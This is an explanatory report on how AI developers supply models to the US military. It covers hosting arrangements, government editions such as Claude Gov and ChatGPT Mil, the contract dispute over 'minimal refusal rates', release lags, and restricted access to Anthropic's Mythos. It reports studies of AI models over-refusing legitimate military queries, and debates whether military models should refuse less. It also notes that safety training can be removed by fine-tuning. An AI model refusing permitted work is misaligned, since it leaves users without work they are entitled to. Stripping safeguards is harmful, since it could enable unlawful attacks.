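# Supplying AI models to military customers: which versions are released and how they are installed and supported

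## What is supplied when a military buys an AI model?

Armed forces now use general-purpose AI models that commercial companies built mainly for civilian customers. Most of these are large language models, which read and write text. They include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, and xAI's Grok. Military staff use them to summarise documents, write software and sift intelligence reports. It is often unclear what a military receives when it buys a model. The developer may deliver a copy of the model or only a connection to one, and other companies often act as intermediaries between the developer and the military user.

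Most of the public evidence is about the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since 2025), which announces its larger AI deals in press releases and has had to defend its side of a dispute with one supplier in open court.

### The model and the software around it

A finished model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through it and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts well what comes next. The weights then stay the same unless somebody trains the model again.

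Inference is the running of a finished model on new input. The user's input, or prompt, is a string of words and fragments of words. The computer combines it with the weights to get a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Anthropic says in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against the Defense Department and other agencies in March, that as a result the same prompt can produce two different answers and a model can be confidently wrong. Inference with a large model takes racks of specialised chips, but anyone with the weights and the hardware can do it without the developer's help. The machine needs the prompt in readable form, so whoever runs the machine can see the prompt unless a contract or technical barrier prevents it.

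Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. It changes the weights, so a fine-tuned edition is strictly a different model from its parent, even when the two share a brand name. One example is Anthropic's Claude Gov, which is tuned for national security agencies. Developers use related methods for safety training, which makes a model decline some requests, such as those for help building a bomb. The refusals are stored in the weights and are copied with them, but someone who has the weights and knows how to fine-tune them can remove much of this behaviour.

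The safety stack is separate from the model's weights. It consists of filters, monitoring and classifiers, which are usually smaller models that sort prompts and answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Copying the weights to a new computer does not copy the safety stack, so someone has to install it there and keep it running. Whoever does this controls its settings.

The supply can also include an application, the program that a person opens. ChatGPT is an application, and OpenAI regularly replaces the model underneath it. The military edition, ChatGPT Mil, is available on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's internal portal for commercial models. It centres on chat, files, projects and customised assistants, according to a press release quoted in Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Missing functions can matter as much as the choice of model.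 One unnamed US official told Vincent (2026), for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the software: other programs could not call the model, it had no link to the inbox, and the official could not build agents (set-ups in which a model carries out a task of several steps by itself). This is one person's estimate, and it compares different models as well as different software. The complaint about agents can't apply to every user, since the War Department had already claimed, in its May 2026 press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, that the portal had hundreds of thousands of them.

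The application also controls which documents the model receives. Training a model on secret files is risky, because a user with the right prompt might extract material they are not cleared to see. Erik German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, describes the usual solution, retrieval-augmented generation. If an analyst asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf, the application searches a library that holds only documents within the analyst's clearance, adds the relevant passages to the prompt, and sends it to a commercial model on secure servers. The model composes its answer from those passages without any change to its weights, so the secrets are not stored in them. Such systems often erase the exchange when the session ends.

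### Three forms of supply

A military can connect to a model that someone else runs, have a closed model installed in an environment reserved for government, or download an open-weight model. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models under a licence, but do not publish those of closed models.

| Form of supply | Who holds the weights | Who runs the computers | Who can see the prompts |
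|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The developer, or a cloud provider working with it | The same company | The customer and, within the limits of the contract, the company running the service |
| Closed model in a government-only environment | The operator of the environment holds a copy; the developer keeps the rights | A cloud provider or integrator with security accreditation, or the government itself | The customer and the operator; normally not the developer |
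| Downloaded open weights | The customer, like anyone else who downloads them | The customer, or a contractor of its choice | The customer and any such contractor |

Gemini on GenAI.mil is a hosted service that Google Cloud supplies from its own commercial cloud, which the department has cleared for sensitive unclassified data (Google Cloud, 2025). A developer that hosts its model stays involved in running it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a "cloud-only deployment" with a safety stack that OpenAI runs and updates, and rules out installation on edge devices, meaning local equipment such as drones. Hosting also raises a concern for the customer about its data. German points out that with ordinary commercial services, a document that a user uploads may end up in later training or in a temporary store that the provider can inspect.

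Claude reached the department's secret systems in the second form, inside an environment that the software company Palantir operated. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it can neither see what its models do nor shut them off once the Pentagon has deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in arguing this, because the department was accusing it of meddling in military operations. But the claim is consistent with this arrangement, since a developer that doesn't run the servers and has no connection to them has no obvious way to monitor or stop the models.

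These two forms are less distinct than the table suggests. A cloud provider can reserve data centres for government customers, and a developer can still run its own filters there. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "cloud" in an announcement who holds or runs each part of the system.

The developer of an open-weight model has no further involvement once the customer has downloaded it. Meta publishes its Llama models this way and at first prohibited military use of them, but such a ban is only a legal restriction and does not technically prevent an army from running the model.

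### From the developer to the user

The arrangement that Palantir announced with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) in November 2024 shows what each party supplies. Anthropic, the developer, provided the models, then Claude 3 and 3.5. AWS, the cloud provider, provided the computing and SageMaker, a managed service for running models. Palantir was the integrator, the company that builds a developer's model into a larger system. Its AI Platform connected Claude to the customer's data and tools. Palantir also ran the secure environment, which the Defense Department's Defense Information Systems Agency had accredited for secret data. The user, such as an intelligence analyst, used Claude through Palantir's software.

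Accreditation explains much of this arrangement. Palantir described itself and AWS as among a limited number of companies accredited at the secret level, so a young AI developer could reach classified customers much sooner by using an approved environment than by building one. In a separate deal, Palantir also brought the Claude application, not just the model, into FedStart, its programme for running other companies' software on its accredited infrastructure.

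The chain also means that the military can use a model without a contract with its developer. Anthropic says it began working with defence contractors in 2024 and made its first direct agreement with the department's AI office in 2025. Between those dates, military users could reach Claude only through companies that had their own contracts. That office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), buys models for the whole department and oversees the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for command and control and for combining intelligence. In autumn 2026 the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Its programmes and partnerships continue under the new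 name.

A military can receive the same model by several routes at once. In July 2025 the CDAO (2025) listed three systems that included commercial models: an Army workspace that ran on Ask Sage's software, a department-wide data platform called Advana, and Maven. An integrator can also replace the model and keep the rest of the system. The department kept Palantir's software after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on use. By September 2026, all the Maven and Palantir work had run on other companies' models for months, according to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering.

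### The networks

The US classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, and the Defense Department keeps separate networks for different levels. Everyday work happens on an unclassified network, which is where GenAI.mil began. Secret material travels on SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network. Military planning depends heavily on SIPRNet. *Pentagon’s secret communications network to get upgrade from Booz Allen* (Demarest, 2022) quotes a deputy director of the agency that runs it as saying that "the 'fight' is fought on SIPRNet". Top secret intelligence travels on JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System.

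A model on one of these networks cannot be reached from the others, so a supplier that wants to serve all three has to get a copy installed and approved on each. Announcements usually give an Impact Level (IL), the department's grade for cloud security, instead of the network's name. IL5 is for sensitive unclassified data, IL6 is for secret data, and IL7 is for what Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* describes only as "highly restricted data".

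### Outline of events, 2024 to 2026

- 2024: Meta and OpenAI drop their bans on military use, and Anthropic, which had first built Claude to be "harmless", also opens it to defence work. By November all three are pursuing such business, as Hays (2024) reported in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*. Google still has a policy against building weapons but accepts other military work.
- 14 July 2025: The CDAO makes awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.
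- 9 December 2025: GenAI.mil opens with Gemini, for some 3 million military and civilian personnel. ChatGPT and Grok join it on 31 August 2026.
- February and March 2026: The department labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk in the dispute over limits on use, and the company sues.
- 1 May 2026: The department announces agreements to bring AI onto its classified networks, at IL6 and IL7. The War Department lists eight signatories: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

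The May agreements cover eight companies, but some accounts count seven because the department added Oracle a few hours after the first announcement (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). There were still eight on 6 July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defense secretary asking for the contracts. SpaceX is on the list as a model developer because it had by then absorbed xAI. The eight companies do different jobs in the supply chain, though the department calls them all "frontier artificial intelligence companies". Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle are there at least partly as cloud providers, and NVIDIA is best known for its chips. Reflection is a start-up that intends to publish open-weight models, and Warren asked why the department had picked it when it had not yet released one.

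## Which versions do closed-model developers supply?

Four developers of closed models have made separate editions for the US government: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. A government version can differ from the commercial product in where it runs, how the supplier handles the data, what the application does, or how the model behaves. Buyers cannot tell from the product's name which of these the supplier changed. Claude Gov is a different model from the public Claude, while Google says Gemini for Government is the commercial Gemini running on approved servers.

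| Supplier | Product | Stated differences from the commercial product | Security level | Date available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Gov | Fewer refusals with classified material; better handling of intelligence and defence documents, of certain languages and dialects, and of cybersecurity data | Classified networks, reportedly up to top secret | Announced 5 June 2025, when agencies were already using it |
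| OpenAI | ChatGPT Gov | The agency hosts it in its own Microsoft Azure cloud | Depends on the agency's cloud; meant to help agencies meet IL5 and similar standards | Announced 28 January 2025 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Mil | Government cloud; isolated data; core functions first, others to follow | IL5 | 31 August 2026 |
| Google | Gemini for Government | Government-approved cloud and data controls; same models | IL5 on GenAI.mil | 9 December 2025 on GenAI.mil |
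| SpaceX, as Starshield AI | Grok for Government | Hosting approved for sensitive data; xAI also promised live data from X | IL5 | 31 August 2026 |

### Hosting, data and functions

ChatGPT Gov is the oldest of these products, and OpenAI changed little in it besides the hosting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), an agency installs the application in its own commercial or government Azure cloud and manages security and compliance itself. The product ran GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model. It included many features of ChatGPT Enterprise, the edition for companies, such as file uploads, shared conversations and custom GPTs (assistants that staff set up for a particular task). OpenAI's ordinary usage policies applied.

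Google describes Gemini for Government in much the same way. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the launch of GenAI.mil that military staff would get "the same advanced AI that businesses use every day", according to Google Cloud. The special features that Google has described are all in the software around the model, although Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article from the Pentagon's news service, calls the product the department's "special version of Gemini". Moon (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, lists a dashboard where administrators can audit AI use, a register of active agents, and Model Armor, a filter against harmful content, data leaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document to hijack the model that reads it). Agent Designer lets staff who cannot program build agents by describing them in ordinary language.

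OpenAI launched ChatGPT Mil on 31 August 2026, later than it had expected. Work on a version for controlled unclassified information, the government's term for sensitive material below the classified levels, began in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected a launch in early July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Department of War promised "a familiar commercial experience" and said the product was for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. One defence official told Nextgov/FCW that they liked Gemini for searching and for collecting material from particular sources, and ChatGPT for working on text, which are uses that civilian offices share.

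Grok for Government launched the same day under the brand Starshield AI, named after SpaceX's secure satellite network, according to Gizmodo's *US Military Rolls Out Custom Versions of ChatGPT and Grok for Warfighters*. The Department of War listed three reasoning modes (auto, fast and expert), customisable workspaces, lasting projects and "playbooks" that store an office's procedures for reuse. In *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (December 2025), xAI had also promised defence users "unique access to real-time global insights" from the social network X. The department did not mention this access in its launch announcement, so it is unclear whether the product included it.

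OpenAI and Google both promise to keep the military's data out of their other products. Google Cloud says it never uses data from GenAI.mil to train its "public models", and Moon gives a broader guarantee that Google does not train its foundation models on any customer data. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) says the data stays within the government environment and is not used to train its "public or commercial models". Read literally, this wording would still allow OpenAI to train a government-only model on the data, though the company has not said that it does.

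Some unclassified information is also off limits on GenAI.mil, even though the portal is approved at IL5. The Navy made it the mandatory tool for generative AI at that level but forbids staff to enter personally identifiable or protected health information, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026).

### Changes to the model's behaviour

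Claude Gov is the only product in the table whose developer openly says it changed the model's behaviour. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", handle intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret complex cybersecurity data better. Only people who work in classified environments can use them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025) dates the announcement to 5 June 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product as saying the models can run at the top secret level.

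Anthropic's claim about refusals covers only classified material, not violence or weapons in general. A plausible reason for the change is that a model trained for the public may treat a document marked secret as a leak and decline to summarise it, which makes it of little use to an analyst who regularly reads such documents. Anthropic published no figures for any of the four improvements, so outsiders can't tell how much less often Claude Gov declines these requests than the public model does. The company says the models went through the same safety testing as its other Claude models, but it has not published those results either.

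Vincent reported that Claude was also due to join GenAI.mil until the dispute over limits on use stopped the plan. All three products on the portal therefore come from developers that have not described any change in how their models respond.

OpenAI's position is the least clear. It calls ChatGPT Mil a custom version and says the models have safeguards at both the model and the platform level, "supporting all lawful uses". This could mean that OpenAI kept its ordinary safeguards because it thinks they don't block lawful work, or that it loosened them wherever they did. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator thezvi, both sides in the contract negotiations apparently believed that "all legal use" terms would forbid a developer from building in refusals of requests that are legal and otherwise safe. If they were right, the wording of a contract could determine what the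 model refuses.

xAI has offered more than it has described. In July 2025 xAI (2025) advertised custom models for national security to "specific customers", and in December it promised "government-optimized foundation models" for classified work. It did not say in either announcement what it would change in them.

All four developers' July 2025 contracts with the Defense Department provide for changes to their models. The contracts mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Refinement might mean fine-tuning, or using military feedback in the next commercial release.

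### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept, a US news site, got these agreements through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government released more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. One document, labelled P00003, expanded OpenAI's prototype agreement from the previous summer. It required OpenAI to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets", and defined mission models as ones that OpenAI had built for national security work and that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reproduced the passage and noted that the documents did not explain what the problem sets were or which kinds of request the models should stop refusing.

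A separate document that OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026 shows that the company agreed to an expanded version of P00003. It is unclear whether that version contained the definition.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the released document was an early draft from the department, and that the department removed the wording before signing, after OpenAI rejected it.

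The government's answers were less consistent. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether this one was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after the reporters had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer because the Defense Department needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the department's under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was. He promised a full account of how it came to be released, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer wrote that it "was not the final version of that document" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite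 date. A department spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, added that the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". No press coverage up to mid-September 2026 mentions the release of a corrected document.

OpenAI's account is plausible, since contract negotiations produce drafts and officials answering records requests sometimes send the wrong file. But it relies on the word of two parties that have the final text and have not released it. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. Even by OpenAI's account, the department asked for models with minimal refusal rates, since Evans attributes that wording to the department.

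The next version of the contract, dated 27 February 2026, covers OpenAI's work on classified networks. It has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. Mission models therefore seem to have remained in the contract after negotiation, but the parties may have agreed on a milder definition, set some other target for refusals, or left refusals out.

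The denials also concern only the language of the contract, so a developer could decline to be bound to a refusal rate and still supply a model that refuses less. OpenAI has said it is not giving the department "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. That rules out the most extreme reading of the draft, but OpenAI could still be supplying a model whose safety training it adjusted for military work. Evans says the company's tools still refuse uses that cross its published red lines, which cover mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

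### How often models refuse military questions

Ordinary commercial models refuse many military questions, at least when the questions are chosen to provoke refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military language models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models fall short. US Army veterans, including a 20-year veteran of the Special Forces, wrote the main test's 221 queries without AI assistance. The researchers asked them for realistic, common queries that a model was likely to treat as unsafe.

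A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second model checked whether the response was a refusal on safety or policy grounds, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or a statement that the model lacked the information. The researchers counted blank responses separately because these probably came from filters around the model. The table shows their results for some of the better-known models, as percentages of the veterans' queries. It omits the missing-information cases, which were below 1% for each of these models.

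| Model | Answered | Deflected | Blank | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 45.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 95.2 |

OpenAI's models refused far more often than those of the other three suppliers. GPT 5.2 answered about one query in 24. If the department's staff had similar experiences, that would help explain why refusals came up in its negotiations with OpenAI, though the released papers give no reason for the request.

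The blank responses matter to a military buyer because the safety stack is separate from the weights. About an eighth of the queries to Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced no text, and FitzGerald and colleagues think a supplier could fairly easily switch off the filters that cause this for a military customer. That would not remove refusals that come from the model's training. EdgeRunner 20B, the company's own military edition of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, answered 3.0% of the queries, the same share as the original. Teaching a model about military subjects evidently doesn't always make it more willing to discuss them. Anthropic is therefore probably right to list fewer refusals and better handling of defence documents as separate improvements.

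These percentages don't show how often models refuse queries in ordinary work, because the veterans picked queries that they expected models to refuse. Outsiders also can't check whether each query was as legitimate as the researchers believe, because the set the researchers offer to share is a different one, written by a model. The researchers tested public models through commercial services, and no public study has measured refusals by Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil or the other government versions.

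A second test gave almost the opposite result. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when and how troops may use force) and the US military's ethics regulation. One question is what limits apply to an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the attackers must take feasible precautions. Refusals were rare, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Wrong answers were more common. With only three options per question, the best models averaged 95.4% correct across the categories and the weakest, Mistral 7B, averaged 81.1%.

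A model can answer questions about the law of war correctly and still refuse most of what a soldier asks about fighting. GPT-5 Mini, which was tested in both studies, answered 94.3% of the questions correctly in the test by Johns and colleagues but refused 94.7% of the veterans' queries. Johns and colleagues asked about rules that anyone can look up in a published manual, and they removed violent content from their questions by hand, whereas the veterans' queries were meant to sound dangerous.

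Ordinary military vocabulary seemed to trigger the refusals that did occur in the multiple-choice test. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined some questions about weapons control, apparently because of words such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Qwen 3 Next 80B, a Chinese model, refused questions about the law of neutrality. DeepSeek R1, the most willing of the public models in FitzGerald's test, refused questions in nine of the twelve categories in this one. Some of these may not have been real refusals, because Johns and colleagues counted any response that did not match one of the three options as a refusal, which would include badly formatted answers.

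### Should a military model refuse less?

The argument for fewer refusals starts from the fact that military action is violent and soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, as FitzGerald and colleagues point out. Safeguards for the public treat questions about these subjects as warning signs, because a developer knows little about who is using a consumer application. On a military network, the user has an account, usually a clearance, and superiors who can punish misuse. Johns and colleagues add that even rare refusals can do damage, because they tend to fall on high-stakes questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticised models that "won't allow you to fight wars", a remark aimed at Anthropic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military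 and civilian workers access*.

Critics see the same refusals as working safeguards. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told the site that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". Missing safeguards matter more where the developer cannot monitor its model. In an installation like the one Palantir ran for Claude, refusals trained into the weights are the developer's only restraint that works without its involvement. But Khlaaf also objects to companies setting the limits, because she considers decisions about targeting and guardrails to be the obligations of states.

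A model that refuses less will answer more hard questions, but not necessarily correctly. In the multiple-choice test, even the strongest models gave wrong answers to about one in twenty questions on the rules governing the use of force. An officer can see a refusal and look elsewhere for help, but a confident mistake about proportionality is much harder to notice.

Neither study tests whether models refuse requests they should refuse, so neither can show what a military would lose by removing refusals. Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure. FitzGerald and colleagues used queries they consider legitimate, filtered requests for illegal activities out of one of their machine-written sets, and conclude that closed military models should reach "zero refusals". A model that met this goal would score perfectly on their test, but it might also help a user plan an attack on a hospital.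 A test that could detect this would mix unlawful requests with lawful ones and count both the lawful requests the model refuses and the unlawful ones it answers.

It therefore matters whether a developer can reduce unwanted refusals while keeping the others. Anthropic's description of Claude Gov suggests that the company tried to do this, since it ties the change to one kind of material. The definition in the OpenAI document had no such limit and would have applied to any request.

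## Do militaries get a developer's most capable models?

A government version can be older than the public one or, more rarely, newer. For much of 2026, US defence staff used models released to paying customers weeks or months earlier. In the same year, a few agencies, including one inside the Defense Department, used an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release to the public.

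### The lag between public and military versions

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo of 9 January (Department of War, 2026) that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. In June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement and close the "capability gap" between their staff and the public. A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) interpreted that phrase as a tacit admission that classification and procurement rules had left the military behind commercial users.

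| Government version | Underlying model | Public release | Government release | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 28 January 2025 | 260 |
| Claude Gov | Undisclosed | Unknown | By 5 June 2025 | Unknown |
| Gemini for Government | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | April 2026 | About 56 |
| Gemini for Government | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | Same day | 0 |
| ChatGPT Mil | GPT-5.4 Terra | Unconfirmed | 31 August 2026 | Probably over 120 |
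| Grok for Government | Undisclosed | Unknown | 31 August 2026 | Unknown |

The 56-day figure comes from Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business. She said that GenAI.mil users got Gemini 3.1 Pro "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported that the department announced the model on 27 April. Measured to that date, the lag was at least 58 days, nearly twice Hegseth's limit, although defence users had been trying a preview for several weeks.

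Google later made Gemini 3.5 Flash available on the portal the same day the public got it, according to Jonathan Hudgins of Google Public Sector in AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, a sponsored article. The claim comes from the seller, but millions of users could have contradicted it. Flash is Google's name for its lighter, faster models, so this doesn't show that the department would get the largest Gemini as promptly.

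A model that reaches government users after a long lag can still be the developer's best. GPT-4o was more than eight months old when OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, but it was still the company's flagship. ChatGPT Mil, however, launched with an older model, GPT-5.4 Terra. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that the company's latest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, would follow soon. The 120 days in the table are an estimate, based on OpenAI already offering governments a related model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, by 28 April.

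The department gave no model number for Grok for Government, and xAI and SpaceX did not answer Vincent's questions. Even less is public about classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary, said in September that Maven users had "newer versions" of ChatGPT and liked them better than Claude, but he did not say which versions.

Outsiders can't measure how far these models trail the ones developers have in their own laboratories. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that more capable models would arrive "in the coming months". A military that received every model on its public release date would therefore still be behind the developer.

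### Why military users have less

A military user can be worse off than a private customer because security approval takes time, the application lacks functions, the network has too few chips, or the developer has held a model back. Hegseth's 30-day target mainly addresses delays in approval and delivery.

Dahut says Google can get new products accredited faster because it separates government data with software inside its commercial cloud, while some competitors use physically separate data centres. She was promoting Google's cloud, but the same-day release of Gemini 3.5 Flash supports her claim. OpenAI took more than six months, from February to the launch of ChatGPT Mil, though it is unclear how much of that time was spent on security approval.

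A newer model would not add the functions that government systems lack. The official who told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with Claude equalled four hours on government systems blamed those missing functions, not the model. That is one person's estimate, and a second official at the same conference was more content and had told staff not to bring in any product that they hadn't run through AI at least once. But Michael made a similar concession in June, when he said the department was trying to catch up to "what's basic in the commercial world", according to DefenseScoop (2026). If the first official is right about the cause, most of the twelvefold difference would remain even if the department met the 30-day target for every model.

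Computing capacity matters most on classified networks, which can't use a public cloud's chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a New York Times report that intelligence agencies had too few of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Anthropic's Mythos could run on older chips, which made it the only short-term option for those networks.

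### Mythos: government access before the public

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs that exploit them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered it too dangerous for wide release and limited it to about 40 organisations, of which it named 12. Two sources told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret US networks, was using the model. One said other parts of the Defense Department were using it too. Britain's equivalent bodies said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

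Access to Mythos Preview varied among federal agencies. The Commerce Department's AI testing institute had the model by late April, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA got full access around 10 June, without clear instructions from the White House on how to use the model. Technology leaders at several agencies didn't know how to obtain it, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026).

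All this happened after the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios reported that two conflicting court decisions that spring kept the company out of new Pentagon contracts but let it keep working for other agencies. Those decisions explain how CISA and the Commerce Department could use Mythos, but not how the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, could.

The White House seems to have made an exception for the NSA. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved continued supply, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder summarises. The contract, which the parties were still finalising, barred the model from processing Americans' data and reportedly left out the "any lawful use" clause. The White House was therefore ready to accept a surveillance limit for one of the department's own agencies, although the department had refused a very similar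 one. It also wanted to use the contract as a template for deals with other companies.

Michael defended the arrangement in May by treating Mythos as a special case. According to Business Today (2026), which cited Reuters, he called the model's arrival a "national security moment" and said the department was still removing Anthropic's products but needed Mythos to find and patch flaws. His position is coherent if no other model could do the work, but it is hard to reconcile with the department's argument in court that using Anthropic's tools endangers national security. The president's June memorandum lets agencies make such exceptions openly. If they need a supplier that has broken with government policy for operations or testing, they may keep using it for up to a year, but must report each case to the White House. There is no public evidence that the NSA used this procedure.

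The Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Anthropic had given organisations early access through Project Glasswing, which it set up to help defenders secure important software, so offensive work would presumably need a separate agreement.

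On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. From then on, vetted users had the same capability as the public, with fewer restrictions. Fable 5's safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so most people would rarely notice the difference, though a team that writes exploits all day to test its own networks would notice it constantly.

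Three days later the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). The order, issued as export controls, also affected the government's own staff. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose the model. The agency's red teams, who attack its systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does, lost it because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. The NSA may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements. A week before the White House imposed the export controls, Trump had told agencies to make sure that no company could cut them off from an AI system they depended on.

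Some users soon regained access to Mythos 5. By 27 June the government had allowed more than 100 US companies and institutions to use it, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), though it is unclear whether the NSA's analysts had regained access by then. Anthropic kept the same division in its next release, putting Fable 5.1 on general sale and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September.

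### Early access to other developers' models

OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In April, while agencies were unsure whether they could use Mythos, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal, state and foreign government offices. No public account names a US military unit that adopted the model. Google isn't publicly known to have given the military any model before releasing it.

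Early government access to models may become routine. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an order Trump issued in June, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the NSA would use a classified test to decide which models qualify. The order rules out compulsory licensing, so a developer could decline to take part. It also allows for limits on how the government uses a model during the early-access period, so the government may be able to test the model but not use it in operations.

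### Should militaries have the strongest models?

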